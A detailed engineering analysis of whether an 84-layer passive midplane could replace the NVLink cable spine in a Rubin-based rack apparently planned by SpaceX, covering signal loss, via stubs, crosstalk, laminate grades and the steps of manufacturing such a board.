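The word "passive" rules out two kinds of chip that designers can add to a long link: redrivers, which strengthen a signal, and retimers, which read it and send out a fresh copy. A passive board may still have a temperature sensor or a small memory chip that stores its serial number, as long as these are not in the path of the data.

A midplane has the same benefits as the cable spine. The tutorial at Hot Chips in 2025 rated passive copper as the most reliable and cheapest kind of link, with a reach of about one meter at 200 gigabits per second. It put the energy use at about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, which goes into the circuits at each end of the link. At Rubin's launch bandwidth, the GPUs together send about 1,037 terabits per second, and each bit crosses the copper twice, once to a switch chip and once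 from it. The links therefore use roughly 10 kilowatts at full load. Kessel would have to supply this power and remove the heat just as the ground rack does, because replacing the cables with a board doesn't change the chips. The one-meter reach is for cables and connectors, and signals on a board may not travel that far.

ServerNews describes the board only as a replacement for the NVLink cables. The board could also distribute power, as midplanes in many servers do. In the ground rack, a liquid-cooled metal bar carries power at 50 volts to all the trays, and SemiAnalysis says it is rated for more than 5,000 amperes. The 36 Strata boards draw about 4,800 watts each, or 173 kilowatts together, which at 50 volts is nearly 3,500 amperes.

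That is a lot of current for thin copper. Ten layers at a common thickness of 35 micrometers, on a board half a meter wide, would have a combined cross-section of 175 square millimeters. If the current entered at one end, each square millimeter would carry about 20 amperes, roughly three times what household wiring typically carries. The thousands of holes drilled through the board would leave even less copper to carry the current, and the thick insulation around the copper would slow its cooling. A designer could feed the board at several points or use heavier copper, but the ten layers would still take up space that signals could use.

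A higher voltage would help much more. Nvidia plans to supply Kyber racks at 800 volts, according to SiliconANGLE. At that voltage, the same 173 kilowatts needs only 216 amperes, and the same copper produces 1/256 as much heat as at 50 volts, because the heat depends on the square of the current. The supply voltage of Kessel's trays is unknown. If it is 50 volts, SpaceX will probably keep the main supply off the board and use separate metal bars. Nvidia does this even with the small midplane in the compute tray, where power runs separately underneath.

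Slow signals are much easier to add. They indicate that a tray is present, carry its start command, and return its temperature readings. A few wires per tray are enough, and they could run almost anywhere on the board.

Unless the circuit board has a cutout, coolant must go around the board's edge or through the other end of the tray. Lockwood's photographs of a Kyber blade show liquid and NVLink connectors on the same edge, so Nvidia has found a way to put pipes beside a midplane. In Kessel, the board would sit at the inner end of both the compute trays and the switch trays, and any pipe or power contact on that edge would leave less room for the 288 pairs of a compute tray or the 576 of a switch tray.

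## Signal loss in a board and in a cable

Engineers measure how much a signal fades in decibels (dB). A loss of 20 dB leaves a tenth of the voltage, so a signal sent at 0.4 volts arrives at 0.04 volts. A loss of 40 dB leaves a hundredth. Losses in decibels add up along a path, so 2 dB in a connector and 10 dB in a trace make 12 dB. This total is called the path's insertion loss.

### The frequency of an NVLink signal

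Loss rises with frequency, so any estimate has to start from how fast the voltage changes. Links in this speed class use PAM4, a code in which each symbol is one of four voltage levels held for one time slot. Each symbol carries two bits, so a lane running at 224 gigabits per second sends 112 billion symbols per second. The fastest pattern it can send alternates between high and low. One full cycle takes two symbols, so the pattern's frequency is 56 GHz. Engineers usually quote a link's loss at this frequency, called the Nyquist frequency.

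Rubin's Nyquist frequency is 56 GHz, the same as Blackwell's, because Nvidia did not raise the symbol rate. Chu and colleagues give Rubin's rate as 448 gigabits per second per pair, but that number adds together two 224-gigabit signals traveling in opposite directions. If the 448 gigabits were a single signal, the Nyquist frequency would be 112 GHz, and a good board would lose about 1.5 times as much per inch as at 56 GHz.

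The 200 gigabits per second usually quoted for each direction is the useful data, and the rest is overhead such as error correction. PAM4 needs error correction because its signal levels are close together. Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* points out that error correction adds delay, since the receiver has to collect a whole block before correcting it. The comparable Ethernet links run slightly slower, at 106.25 billion symbols per second, so Ethernet engineers quote loss at 53.125 GHz. The difference changes the loss by only about 3 percent.

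### Why the signal fades

At 56 GHz, the skin effect confines nearly all the current to within about 0.3 micrometers of the copper's surface. A typical signal trace is about 17 micrometers thick, so most of its copper carries almost no current. This conducting layer gets thinner as the frequency rises, so the resistance grows with the square root of the frequency.

The surface of the copper therefore has a large effect on signal loss. Foil makers and board factories roughen copper so that it grips the resin, but the bumps can be larger than the conducting skin, which forces the current along an uneven path. Engineers at Samtec, a maker of connectors and cables, compared emerging board materials in Signal Integrity Journal. Their electron microscope images show nodules hanging from the underside of the baseline material's traces. The best material had much smoother foil, and its loss per inch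 was 54 percent of the baseline's. Its traces were also wider than specified and its copper about 30 percent thicker, so smoothness doesn't explain all of the difference. The engineers did not study how well the smooth foil stuck to the board.

The insulation takes a share as well. A fast signal travels as an electromagnetic wave whose electric field extends into the laminate, and the laminate turns some of that energy into heat. Two properties determine how much. The dielectric constant (Dk) describes how strongly the material responds to an electric field, and a higher value slows the signal. The dissipation factor (Df) is a measure of the energy lost in each cycle. All About Circuits derives this formula, with the frequency f in GHz:

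dielectric loss in dB per inch = 2.32 × f × Df × √Dk

*GTC 2026 Outlook* (SEMIVISION, 2026) lists a dielectric constant of about 3.0 and a dissipation factor of 0.0007 for M9 laminate. The dielectric loss at 56 GHz is then 2.32 × 56 × 0.0007 × 1.73, or about 0.16 dB per inch.

The width of the trace doesn't appear in the formula. A wider trace leaks more current into the insulation, but its impedance (the ratio of voltage to current in the wave) is also lower, and the two effects cancel. A designer can, however, reduce copper loss by making the trace wider, if there is room, because copper loss in dB per unit of length is 4.34 times the trace's resistance divided by its impedance.

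Copper causes most of the total loss. The trade magazine PCD&F reports a loss of about 1.05 dB per inch at 56 GHz for a new laminate with a dielectric constant of 2.80 and the same dissipation factor as M9. The test used very smooth foil and traces 7 mils (0.18 millimeters) wide. By the formula, the insulation causes only 0.15 dB of that loss, which leaves 0.9 dB for the copper. Engineers submitted a somewhat older board design to IEEE 802.3 (2022), the group that writes the Ethernet standard. The design had nearly three times the dissipation factor and lost 1.6 dB per inch, about 0.4 dB from the insulation and 1.2 dB from the copper.

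The 1.05 dB is probably close to the best that Kessel could achieve. Samtec's best material averaged 1.4 dB per inch. Some standards bodies were considering a target of 1.1, and Samtec's engineers thought 1.0 optimistic for traces of 5 mils or less. Their measurements date from 2023 or earlier, and foils have improved since. But they tested at room temperature with traces just under the surface, which are more favorable conditions than those inside an 84-layer board. Warming copper from 20 to 70 °C raises its loss by about 9 percent.

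### What M9 and M10 mean

The "M" in "M8" comes from Megtron, Panasonic's line of low-loss laminates (SemiAnalysis, 2026). Panasonic (2022) introduced Megtron 8 for network equipment running at 800 gigabits per second. The industry now uses the names as performance tiers, so an "M8" laminate can come from Panasonic, Elite Material (EMC) in Taiwan or Doosan in South Korea. Other Taiwanese suppliers include TUC, Iteq, Nan Ya Plastics and Ventec (Wang, 2026).

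M9 material generally combines reinforcing cloth made of quartz, also called Q-glass, with a grade of copper foil called HVLP4. A higher HVLP number means smoother copper. TrendForce (2025) listed this combination for the small midplane and network boards in Rubin's compute trays, with "up to 104 layers" for the group. But by February 2026, Nvidia was considering a return to glass cloth. Chu and colleagues wrote that quartz absorbs less, is stronger and expands less with heat, but costs several times as much as the best glass and is harder to process.

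The grade doesn't determine a laminate's composition or its exact loss. SEMIVISION associates M8 with ordinary E-glass, while TrendForce lists a special low-loss glass in Rubin's M8-class switch board. Semicon Leaders Asia's *ACCM Introduces Breakthrough Materials to Solve AI Accelerator Packaging Constraints* describes a "Tier 9" laminate with a dissipation factor of 0.001 instead of 0.0007. That raises the dielectric loss to 0.22 dB per inch, which is still small compared with the copper loss. A material's dissipation factor can also be higher at 56 GHz than at the lower frequency where its maker measured it.

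The glass cloth also affects timing. Glass and resin have different dielectric constants, so if one conductor of a pair runs over more glass than the other, its half of the signal arrives late. A signal takes about 1,730 picoseconds to travel 30 centimeters in M9, so a 0.1 percent mismatch in travel time between the conductors is 1.7 picoseconds. Each symbol lasts 8.9 picoseconds. Connector Tips describes a cable for 224-gigabit links whose two conductors differ in delay by at most 1.75 picoseconds.

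Very little is public about M10. No one has published a dielectric constant or dissipation factor for the material in Kessel's board, and the name indicates only that it should outperform M9. In July, *Elite Material, TUC race ahead in AI CCL push* (Wang, 2026) reported that both grades were being tested, with mass production expected in 2027 or 2028.

According to the formula, even if M10's insulation absorbed nothing, the loss would be only 0.16 dB per inch lower than with M9, or about 3.5 dB lower on a 56-centimeter trace. M10 might help more by reducing the copper loss, where most of the remaining gains are. A lower dielectric constant would do this by letting a designer use wider traces at the same impedance and board thickness, and so would smoother foil, which may come with a new grade.

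### Reflections from the unused end of a via

When a via runs through the whole board but its signal leaves at an inner layer, the rest of the plated hole is a dead end called a stub. Part of the signal continues down the stub, reflects from the open end and comes back. If the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long, the round trip delays the reflection by half a cycle, and it cancels much of the signal passing the junction. This happens at a frequency of

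f = c ÷ (4 × length × √Dk)

where c is the speed of light. With a dielectric constant of 3.0, a stub 1 millimeter long resonates at about 43 GHz, and one of 0.77 millimeters resonates at exactly 56. The surroundings of the hole shift these values slightly. According to Altium's *Your Complete Guide to Via Stub Analysis*, the effective dielectric constant around a single via can differ from the laminate's by up to about 10 percent, which would lower the 43 GHz to 41.

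An 84-layer board can have much longer stubs. The board submitted to IEEE 802.3 had 30 layers in 3 millimeters, and at the same spacing 84 layers would be about 8.4 millimeters thick. If a signal left its via halfway down, the remaining 4.2 millimeters would form a stub that resonates near 10 GHz and at every odd multiple, including 31 and 52 GHz. Simonovich warns in *Stub Termination* that a resonance near the Nyquist frequency is devastating at the receiver.

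Stubs are harder to avoid on a midplane than on a backplane. On a backplane, both connectors are on the same face, so a designer can route the fastest signals on a deep layer and leave only short stubs at both ends. In Kessel, the connectors are on opposite faces, so a layer that leaves a short stub at one end leaves a long one at the other, and their lengths always add up to the full thickness of the board.

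Adjusting the copper around the hole hardly helps. In measurements reported in *influence of via stub length and antipad size* (Design007 Magazine, 2014), stub length explained 98 percent of the variation in resonance frequency, and the size of the clearance around the via explained less than 2 percent. So the factory has to drill the stubs out or use vias that stop at the right layer. *200 Gb/s PAM4 Channel Sweep Designs* (Mellitz and Gore, 2023) assumes that no more than 0.15 millimeters of stub would remain, which moves the resonance far above the signal's frequencies.

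Rubin's two-way signaling makes reflections more harmful. In a one-way link, energy that bounces back from a via returns to the transmitter, where there is no receiver for it to disturb. In Rubin, the same chip also receives on that pair, so its hybrid circuit has to subtract these echoes too. Nvidia's researchers tested an earlier two-way link over 1.2 millimeters, and Tech Design Forum's *Nvidia proposes split-level link for chiplet interconnect* describes how they matched the line with a simple network of resistors and capacitors that they tuned at start-up. A path with connectors and deep vias produces a much more complicated echo.

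### Crosstalk

Signals also leak between neighboring pairs, especially under a connector, where hundreds of vias run side by side through the board with only ground vias between them. A signal passing from one face of an 8.4-millimeter board to the other runs close to other vias for the board's full thickness.

The most damaging leak comes from a neighbor transmitting at the same end as the receiver, because that signal is still at full strength. Suppose the incoming signal has lost 30 dB, which leaves about 3 percent of its voltage. If one neighbor leaks 1 percent of its own voltage, the interference is about a third as large as the signal, just enough to make one PAM4 level look like the next. This example is somewhat pessimistic because the slower parts of a signal lose less than 30 dB, but it also includes only one neighbor. A set of connector models submitted to IEEE 802.3 (2023) included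 eight interfering pairs at the near end and seven at the far end.

In an ordinary link, designers can place the outgoing pairs away from the incoming ones. They can't do this with Rubin because every pair carries signals in both directions. Rubin's hybrid subtracts the chip's own outgoing signal from the same pair, but it doesn't remove signals that leak in from neighboring pairs. The cable spine has the same problem at its connectors, but along the cables each pair has its own shield.

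### Board against cable

The spine uses twinaxial cable, or twinax, which has two wires side by side in low-loss insulation with a shield around them. In Mellitz and Gore's models, adding 80 centimeters of fairly thick twinax (27 gauge, with wires 0.36 millimeters across) increases the loss by 5.7 to 6.0 dB, or about 0.19 dB per inch. That is less than a fifth of the best board's loss per inch. Thinner 33-gauge twinax loses about 0.33 dB per inch. The round wires are smooth, and a 27-gauge wire has about three times as much surface per inch as a 7-mil trace.

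The next table applies these losses to distances from the two designs. The cable rows use the average cable length in Blackwell's spine and the approximate length of its longest run. The board rows use the vertical distances calculated earlier for Kessel at the ground rack's tray spacing. The lower loss assumes 27-gauge cable or a board that loses 1.05 dB per inch, and the higher loss assumes 33-gauge cable or a board that loses 1.4 dB per inch. Connectors add further loss that the table doesn't include.

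| Path | Length | Lower loss | Higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, average | 62 cm | 4.5 dB | 8 dB |
| Cable, longest | 100 cm | 7 dB | 13 dB |
| Board, average, switch trays at mid-height | 22 cm | 9 dB | 12 dB |
| Board, average, switch trays spread out | 27 cm | 11 dB | 15 dB |
| Board, longest, switch trays at mid-height | 56 cm | 23 dB | 31 dB |
| Board, longest, switch trays spread out | 73 cm | 30 dB | 40 dB |

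So the average board path loses more than the average cable even though it is less than half as long. But every link in a rack uses the same kind of transmitter and receiver, which must already work over the longest cable. That cable loses 7 to 13 dB, about as much as 18 to 32 centimeters of the better board. With the switch trays packed at mid-height, about three quarters of the compute tray and switch tray pairs are within 30 centimeters of each other. If Nvidia uses the thinner cable, those links could work with little or no more loss than Rubin's chips already handle, but the remaining quarter would need some additional way to handle the loss.

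### Whether the longest paths fit the budget

Chip designers and system builders agree on a maximum loss that a receiver must tolerate. In *200 Gb/s per lane KR Backplane Objective Proposal*, Mellitz, Gore and colleagues (2023) proposed 40 dB from one chip to the other for Ethernet at 200 gigabits per second per lane. This was a compromise between the 36 or 37 dB that chip designers had asked for and the 42 to 45 dB that system builders had asked for. It is achievable, since Synopsys' *Achieving Seamless Interoperability with 224 Gbps SerDes* cites a 2024 transceiver designed for a loss of 40 dB.

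The midplane can use only part of this. A budget presented to IEEE 802.3 (2023) for external copper cables leaves 17 dB for a cable and its two connectors if the equipment at both ends has normal losses, and 27 dB if both ends have low losses. A midplane and its connectors occupy the same position in the link. In Mellitz and Gore's models, each connector and its vias lose about 2 dB, which would leave 13 or 23 dB for the trace. At 1.05 dB per inch, the trace could be 31 centimeters long with 13 dB, or 56 centimeters with 23 dB.

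The second figure happens to match Kessel's longest path with the switch trays at mid-height, but with no margin. Ten centimeters of sideways travel would add another 4 dB of loss, and loss rises as the board warms. The trays would also need exceptionally low loss. The low-loss case allows 6.5 dB at each end, and Mellitz and Gore put the loss inside the chip's package at 4.6 dB for 18 millimeters of wiring. That would leave less than 2 dB for the tray's board, or under 5 centimeters of trace. A GPU might sit that close to its connector, but four switch chips sharing one tray probably can't.

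Ethernet's 40 dB limit is also too high for Rubin, because two-way signaling tolerates much less insertion loss, according to Chu and colleagues. If the error in the subtracted copy must stay below a tenth of the incoming signal, the copy has to be accurate to 1 percent when the incoming signal has lost 20 dB and to 0.1 percent when it has lost 40 dB. Nvidia hasn't published the limit for NVLink.

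SpaceX could reduce these losses by placing the GPUs nearer the midplane, if it designs its own compute boards. The effect can be large. In simulations submitted to IEEE 802.3 (2023), raising the loss of the board at each end from 3.8 to 9.8 dB raised the total from 19.3 to 31.4 dB. SpaceX could also reserve the widest traces for the longest routes, though these would take up more space on the board.

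Bringing the trays closer together would reduce the loss most. If Kessel kept the ground rack's 44-millimeter spacing, shorter paths would probably make up for the lossier board on most links but not on the longest. At 30 millimeters, the longest path would shrink from 56 to 38 centimeters and lose about 16 dB on the better board, only a few decibels more than a meter of thin cable. The midplane is therefore electrically plausible in a compact rack, but much less so in one as tall as Nvidia's.

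## How an 84-layer board is made and where it fails

Placing the trays closer together would make the board easier to manufacture as well as helping the signals. With trays 30 millimeters apart, Kessel's midplane would be about 540 millimeters tall, short enough to fit on a common production panel of 457 by 610 millimeters. At the ground rack's spacing, it would be 800 millimeters tall, and SpaceX would need a supplier with equipment for oversized boards. Such panels are also awkward to handle because of their weight, according to the patent *Method of electroplating a workpiece having high-aspect ratio holes*.

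A factory makes an 84-layer board in the same basic steps as an ordinary server board. It can replace a defective layer until it presses the layers together. After that, ServerNews notes, a defect in a single layer can make the whole board useless.

### Etching and inspecting the layers

The factory starts with thin sheets of laminate, called cores, that have copper on both sides. It coats each core with a light-sensitive film, exposes the circuit pattern with a laser, washes off the unexposed film and dissolves the copper that this uncovers. Each core provides two layers, and the foil on the board's two outer surfaces adds two more, so an 84-layer board usually takes 41 cores, compared with nine for a 20-layer board.

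The insulation in the thinnest cores is about 50 micrometers thick, half as thick as office paper, so a core can easily crease or stretch in the machines. OKI, a Japanese electronics company, makes boards with more than 100 layers for chip testing. To reach 124 layers, it had to develop thinner materials, tools to suit them, and an automatic system to move them through the factory (OKI, 2025).

A camera then photographs each etched face, and software compares the image with the design. This is the last time anyone can see the inner layers directly. Kessel's 5,184 pairs have 10,368 conductors, which add up to 2.3 to 2.8 kilometers of trace at the average distances calculated earlier, 22 to 27 centimeters. A gap of a tenth of a millimeter anywhere breaks a connection. If the inspection finds one at this stage, the manufacturer loses only that core.

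Fast signals need smooth copper, which gives the resin less to grip. If the bond is too weak, the layers can separate when the board heats up later, a defect called delamination.

### Keeping the layers aligned

Each via must pass through a small copper pad on every layer it connects to, and through a clearance in the copper of every layer it must avoid. Engineers call the alignment of the layers registration. Sood and Sindjui (2018) define misregistration as the largest variation between the centers of the pads along one plated hole, in *A Comparison of Registration Errors Among Suppliers of Printed Circuit Boards*. If a pad is too far out of position, the drill can break through its edge and leave an open circuit. A hole that comes too close to other copper can cause a short circuit, sometimes an intermittent one.

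The machines are accurate. Sherrieb (2018), in *The Importance of Registration in PCB Manufacturing Processes*, gives tolerances of about 10 micrometers for punching the alignment holes in a core, placing one layer on the next, and drilling with X-ray guidance. The placement error can reach about 50 micrometers over a whole stack.

The material moves much farther. A core shrinks when etching away copper releases stress in it, and it shrinks further in the press, so the factory makes each pattern slightly too large to compensate. Kelley's *When Precision is not good enough* analyzes production records for more than 20,000 cores to find how much larger the patterns should have been. The table gives the results for three thicknesses over a length of 610 millimeters. "Grain" is the lengthwise direction of the glass cloth.

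| Insulation in the core | Average shrinkage along the grain | Average shrinkage across the grain | Standard deviation along the grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µm | 535 µm | 187 µm | 219 µm |
| 100 µm | 458 µm | 188 µm | 174 µm |
| 250 µm | 336 µm | 250 µm | 123 µm |

Thin cores therefore shrink more along the grain and are also less predictable, and a board with 84 layers has to use thin cores.

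The cloth causes the difference between the two directions. Weavers keep the lengthwise threads under tension, so these threads lie straighter and restrict the resin's expansion more. Yuhas, Vorres and colleagues, in *The Importance of CTE in Multi-Layer Registration and Improved Measurement Methods*, heated a laminate without copper to 200 °C. It grew by 1,400 parts per million along the grain and more than 2,200 across it. On a 54-centimeter board, that difference is over 0.4 millimeters.

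Kelley found that cores with mostly bare faces, as in signal layers, shrink more than cores covered in copper, so a single correction may not work for all 41 cores. If Kessel's signal and ground layers alternate, every core has one of each, and the cores should shrink by similar amounts. But a core with very different patterns on its two faces can distort, and Yuhas and colleagues list such asymmetry among the causes of misregistration.

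For the small pads around laser-drilled holes, Kelley calculated that a pattern's scale must be right to within 0.017 percent. Even in the most predictable group of cores, a factory relying on averages would miss that target for 19 percent of them, or about eight cores in an 84-layer board. The pads under Kessel's connectors could tolerate more error if they are larger, though larger pads leave less room for traces. A 0.3-millimeter hole in a 0.5-millimeter pad can be off by 0.1 millimeters in any direction, which allows a scale error of 0.037 percent on a board 54 centimeters tall and aligned at its center.

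Kelley's figures are for a first attempt at an unfamiliar design, in one common resin. A factory that makes the same midplane repeatedly can X-ray each batch and correct the patterns for the next, so registration should improve. The early batches could be expensive. No one has published shrinkage data for M10.

Poor registration can ruin much simpler boards. An engineer writing in I-Connect007's *Material Matters* investigated a batch of 12-layer backplanes, each 4.5 millimeters thick, in which 30 percent failed the electrical test. Most of the failed boards had short circuits caused by misaligned inner layers, and earlier batches had often failed at the same rate.

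### Resin flow and warping in the press

Workers stack the cores on pins, with sheets of prepreg (glass cloth in partly cured resin) between them. Under heat and pressure, the resin melts, flows into the gaps between the traces, and then hardens. While it is liquid, the cores can slide out of alignment. Most factories use a press that first draws a vacuum to remove moisture and trapped gas, so that the resin flows at a lower pressure. According to VSE's *Avoiding PCB Misregistration During Fabrication* (2024), this can reduce misregistration by 25 to 50 micrometers. An autoclave presses with hot gas, which applies the same pressure everywhere, but VSE considers it too slow for large batches.

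Resin has to fill the space where the factory has etched copper away. An empty area in one 17-micrometer layer makes little difference, but if 40 signal layers are empty in the same place, the missing copper adds up to 0.68 millimeters, compared with about 0.15 millimeters for the nine signal layers of a 20-layer board. The press then squeezes hardest where copper is plentiful, such as under the connectors, and too little resin may reach the other areas, leaving voids that are hard to see from outside. A void can later start a delamination, or plating solution can seep into it and cause a short circuit. Designers fill empty areas with unconnected patches of copper to even out the thickness, but they have to keep these patches away from fast traces.

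Boards warp when one half shrinks more than the other. Rush PCB's *Manufacturing and Assembly Challenges of Ultra-Thin and High Layer Count Rigid PCBs* calls warping a common problem in boards with many thin layers. If the two halves of a board 54 centimeters long and 7.7 millimeters thick differed in shrinkage by 0.03 percent, the standard formula for a two-layer strip gives a bow of about 2 millimeters at the middle. The industry standard IPC-6012 allows boards with surface-mounted parts to bow by 0.75 percent of their length, or 4 millimeters here. That limit is probably too loose for a midplane, since the contacts of 27 trays have to engage fully on both faces.

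A thick board warps less than a thin one for the same difference in shrinkage, but is much harder to flatten. Stiffness increases with the cube of thickness, so a 7.7-millimeter board is more than 50 times as stiff as a 2-millimeter one. Bolting it to a frame may bend the frame instead of flattening the board. Once the board is flat, its stiffness helps it withstand the force of the trays being plugged in.

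### How thick the board would be

The next table gives estimates of the thickness of Kessel's board, based on standard materials. An 84-layer board has 83 layers of insulation between its copper layers. The estimates assume each copper layer is 17 micrometers thick and all the insulation layers are equally thick, with a thickness chosen from the range of cores in Kelley's data. The aspect ratio is the board's thickness divided by the diameter of a drilled hole. The hole sizes, 0.3 and 0.5 millimeters, are standard drill sizes in a guide from the American board maker TTM.

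| Insulation between layers | Estimated board thickness | Aspect ratio, 0.3 mm hole | Aspect ratio, 0.5 mm hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µm | 5.6 mm | 19:1 | 11:1 |
| 75 µm | 7.7 mm | 26:1 | 15:1 |
| 100 µm | 9.7 mm | 32:1 | 19:1 |

Estimates based on real boards fall in a similar range. OKI's 124-layer board is 7.6 millimeters thick, and at the same layer spacing an 84-layer board would be 5.1 millimeters thick. At the spacing of the 30-layer design submitted to the Ethernet standards group, it would be 8.4 millimeters thick. An ordinary 20-layer board is about 2 millimeters thick, which gives 0.3-millimeter holes an aspect ratio of about 7:1.

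The thinner estimates conflict with the low signal loss that Kessel needs. A wider trace needs more insulation above and below it to keep the right impedance. The best loss quoted earlier, 1.05 dB per inch, came from traces 0.18 millimeters wide. These need roughly 0.3 millimeters between ground layers, so a board with 40 such signal layers would be 12 or 13 millimeters thick. With 75 micrometers of insulation, the traces could be only about half as wide. Their copper loss would be roughly 1.6 dB per inch instead of 0.9, which is worse than the higher-loss board in the earlier comparison with cable. SpaceX could compromise by using wide traces only for the longest routes, on perhaps ten signal layers, which would add about a millimeter to the board's thickness. Otherwise the trays would have to be even closer together.

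### Drilling the holes

Each of the 20,736 signal holes has to meet its pads deep inside the board, but a thin drill bends and drifts off course. For its 124-layer board, OKI drilled halfway from one face, then turned the board over and drilled from the other, company representatives told Shaughnessy (2025) in *OKI Launches 124-Layer Circuit Board Technology*. This halves the depth of each cut, but if the two cuts are slightly out of line, they leave a step in the hole's wall that makes plating harder.

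Tougher laminates also wear out the drills. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs underneath*, reported that drill bits wear out ten times faster than normal as AI server boards approach 78 layers. If a bit ordinarily lasts 2,000 holes, it would last only 200 at that rate, and Kessel's signal holes alone would use up about 100 bits per board. A worn bit leaves a rough hole and generates more heat, which melts resin and smears it over the cut edges of the inner copper. The factory removes the smear with plasma or chemicals. Any that remains in the middle of a deep hole will separate the plating from the layer it should connect to.

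### Why copper plating thins in deep holes

The wall of a new hole is mostly insulation, so the factory first coats it chemically with a very thin film of copper. It then puts the board in a copper solution and passes a current through the solution to thicken the film. The copper grows fastest at the mouth of the hole because the current has to pass through a long, narrow column of solution to reach the middle, and fresh copper ions arrive there slowly.

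Platers measure the result as throwing power, the thickness of copper in the middle of the hole as a percentage of the thickness on the board's surface. *Using Periodic Pulse Reverse (PPR) for Plating Thick Panel Applications*, by Reddington, Hamm and colleagues (2004), reported results for boards up to 10.2 millimeters thick, plated with a current that reverses briefly many times a second. The paper's "difficulty factor" is the board's thickness squared divided by the hole's diameter, both measured in inches.

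| Board thickness | Hole diameter | Aspect ratio | Difficulty factor | Throwing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 mm | 0.34 mm | 7:1 | 0.64 | 97% |
| 4.8 mm | 0.30 mm | 16:1 | 2.9 | 92% |
| 7.6 mm | 0.5 mm | 15:1 | 4.5 | 73% |
| 10.2 mm | 0.6 mm | 17:1 | 6.2 | 73% |

The middle two rows have nearly the same aspect ratio, but the thicker board did much worse, even though the chemists had halved the current to make plating more even. Thickness makes plating harder in two ways, because a longer hole has more wall to plate, which takes more current, and the current has to travel farther.

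A 7.7-millimeter Kessel board with 0.5-millimeter holes would have a difficulty factor of 4.6, almost the same as the third row of the table. With 0.3-millimeter holes the factor would be 7.7, higher than any in the table. Larger holes are easier to plate but block more of the routes between connector rows, and the 84-layer estimate depends on those routes being open. The smaller holes may still be feasible, because Gugliotti, Bellemare and colleagues (2020) describe pulse plating as well established for aspect ratios up to 30:1.

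Reversing the current helps because it dissolves some of the excess copper at the mouth and gives fresh ions time to reach the middle. It also leaves more accelerator, the additive that speeds up plating, inside the hole than on the surface. But *Ultra-Uniform Copper Deposition in High Aspect Ratio Plated through Holes* (2022) found voids in the copper when the current reversed too often or too strongly. That experiment used holes 1.5 millimeters deep, with an aspect ratio of only 5:1, so its best settings may not suit a midplane.

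With a throwing power of 73 percent, plating 25 micrometers of copper in the middle of a hole puts 34 micrometers on the surface, and thicker copper is harder to etch into fine shapes. Plating is also slow. Reddington and colleagues wrote that boards 8 millimeters thick could take 12 hours or more with a steady current, and that their own process took six hours or less for difficulty factors above 4.

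A hole with thin copper in the middle may still pass an electrical test. When the board heats up, the laminate expands more than the copper and stretches the plating, which can crack at its thinnest point. Good plating can prevent this. Reddington and colleagues floated samples, including 7.6-millimeter boards with 0.5-millimeter holes, on molten solder at 288 °C six times. They found no cracks in the hole walls and only small partial cracks at a few corners.

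### Drilling out the unused ends

Stubs must be very short for electrical reasons, so the factory drills the board again. In this step, called back-drilling, it uses a wider bit to remove the plating from the part of a hole that the signal doesn't use, and stops just before the layer where the signal leaves. TTM's *Back Drill Design Guideline* calls this the "must not cut" layer. TTM aims for a stub of 0.18 millimeters, plus or minus 0.13, so the actual stub can be 0.05 to 0.30 millimeters long. Stubs in the Ethernet models discussed earlier were at most 0.15 millimeters long. TTM offers tighter limits for some designs. AdvancedPCB's *Mastering Back Drilling in PCB Manufacturing* gives a usual target of 0.20 to 0.25 millimeters or less.

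In a 7.7-millimeter board, the layers are 0.09 millimeters apart, so TTM's full tolerance range covers nearly three layers. The inner layers also aren't always at their planned depth, which is a more serious problem. If the board comes out of the press 5 percent too thick, a layer in the middle is 0.19 millimeters too deep, an error larger than the tolerance. In a 2-millimeter board, the same 5 percent moves the middle layer by 0.05 millimeters. AdvancedPCB writes that experienced factories record a separate depth correction for each panel. But resin flow can also make the thickness vary within a panel.

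Nearly all of Kessel's signal holes would need back-drilling, to about 40 different depths from each face. If TTM's tolerance corresponds to three standard deviations, a common target in manufacturing, 0.27 percent of the holes would fall outside it, or about 56 per board. Many of these would still work, since a stub slightly over the limit may be harmless. The electrical test will detect a hole drilled so deep that it cuts its own connection, but not one drilled too shallow, which causes data errors only at full speed.

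The wider bit also has to stay centered on the original hole. TTM makes the bit 0.2 millimeters larger in diameter than the hole, so drilling more than 0.1 millimeters off center leaves a sliver of copper on one side. TTM also requires 0.15 millimeters of clearance between the bit and any other copper, which further narrows the gaps between connector rows.

A midplane has an additional restriction if its connectors have pins that press into plated holes, because each pin needs some length of plating to grip. If that length is 1 millimeter, the factory can't remove the plating within 1 millimeter of the connector, and a signal that leaves through a layer in that zone may have a long stub. The zone contains about 11 layers, and Kessel has connectors on both faces, so about 22 of the 84 layers would be poor choices for NVLink. The remaining 62 would provide about 31 signal layers if they alternate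 with ground, fewer than the 36 in the earlier estimate. Shorter pins or connectors that sit on surface pads would avoid some of this loss.

### Surface finish, testing and connectors

The factory next patterns the outer copper and covers the exposed metal with a thin finish, such as tin or silver, to prevent corrosion. The layer count affects these steps mainly by making the holes deeper. Liquid has to flow through them and rinse out completely, because any residue can corrode the plating later.

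The factory runs the electrical test after it has paid for all 41 cores, the pressing, the drilling and the plating. Probes touch the ends of each connection to check that current flows along it and doesn't leak into any other. The test finds breaks and short circuits, but its signals are too slow to reveal long stubs or traces with the wrong impedance. The factory has to measure those with high-frequency equipment, often on a small test strip from the edge of the same panel.

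Finally, workers or machines push in the connectors. Backplane connectors commonly have springy "press-fit" pins that grip the walls of the holes without solder. According to the patent on plating deep holes, uneven copper makes these connectors difficult to mount. With a throwing power of 73 percent, a hole is about 0.02 millimeters narrower at its mouth than in its middle, and with 50 percent it would be 0.05 millimeters narrower. A pin can bend or lose its plating if the hole is too tight, and it makes poor contact if the hole is too loose. On a midplane, the factory also has to support the first face, already full of connectors, while it presses connectors into the second.

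### Joining several thinner boards

SpaceX could avoid the deepest holes by having the midplane made as two 42-layer boards, each about 3.8 millimeters thick. A 0.3-millimeter hole through one of them would have an aspect ratio of 13:1 and a difficulty factor of 1.9, well within the range where Reddington and colleagues achieved throwing power above 90 percent. The holes for the compute connectors would also end in the middle of the midplane, so they wouldn't block routes among the switch connectors on the other side.

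A factory can join the boards with a metal paste. *PTH Core-to-Core Interconnect Using Sintered Conductive Pastes*, by Matthews, Holcomb and colleagues, describes the process. The factory finishes each board, fills its holes and covers them with copper caps. It attaches a sheet of prepreg to one board, cuts openings over the caps with a laser and fills the openings with paste. It then aligns the boards and presses them together with heat. The heat melts solder particles in the paste, which combine with other metal particles and bond to the caps. The resulting alloy doesn't melt again at soldering temperatures.

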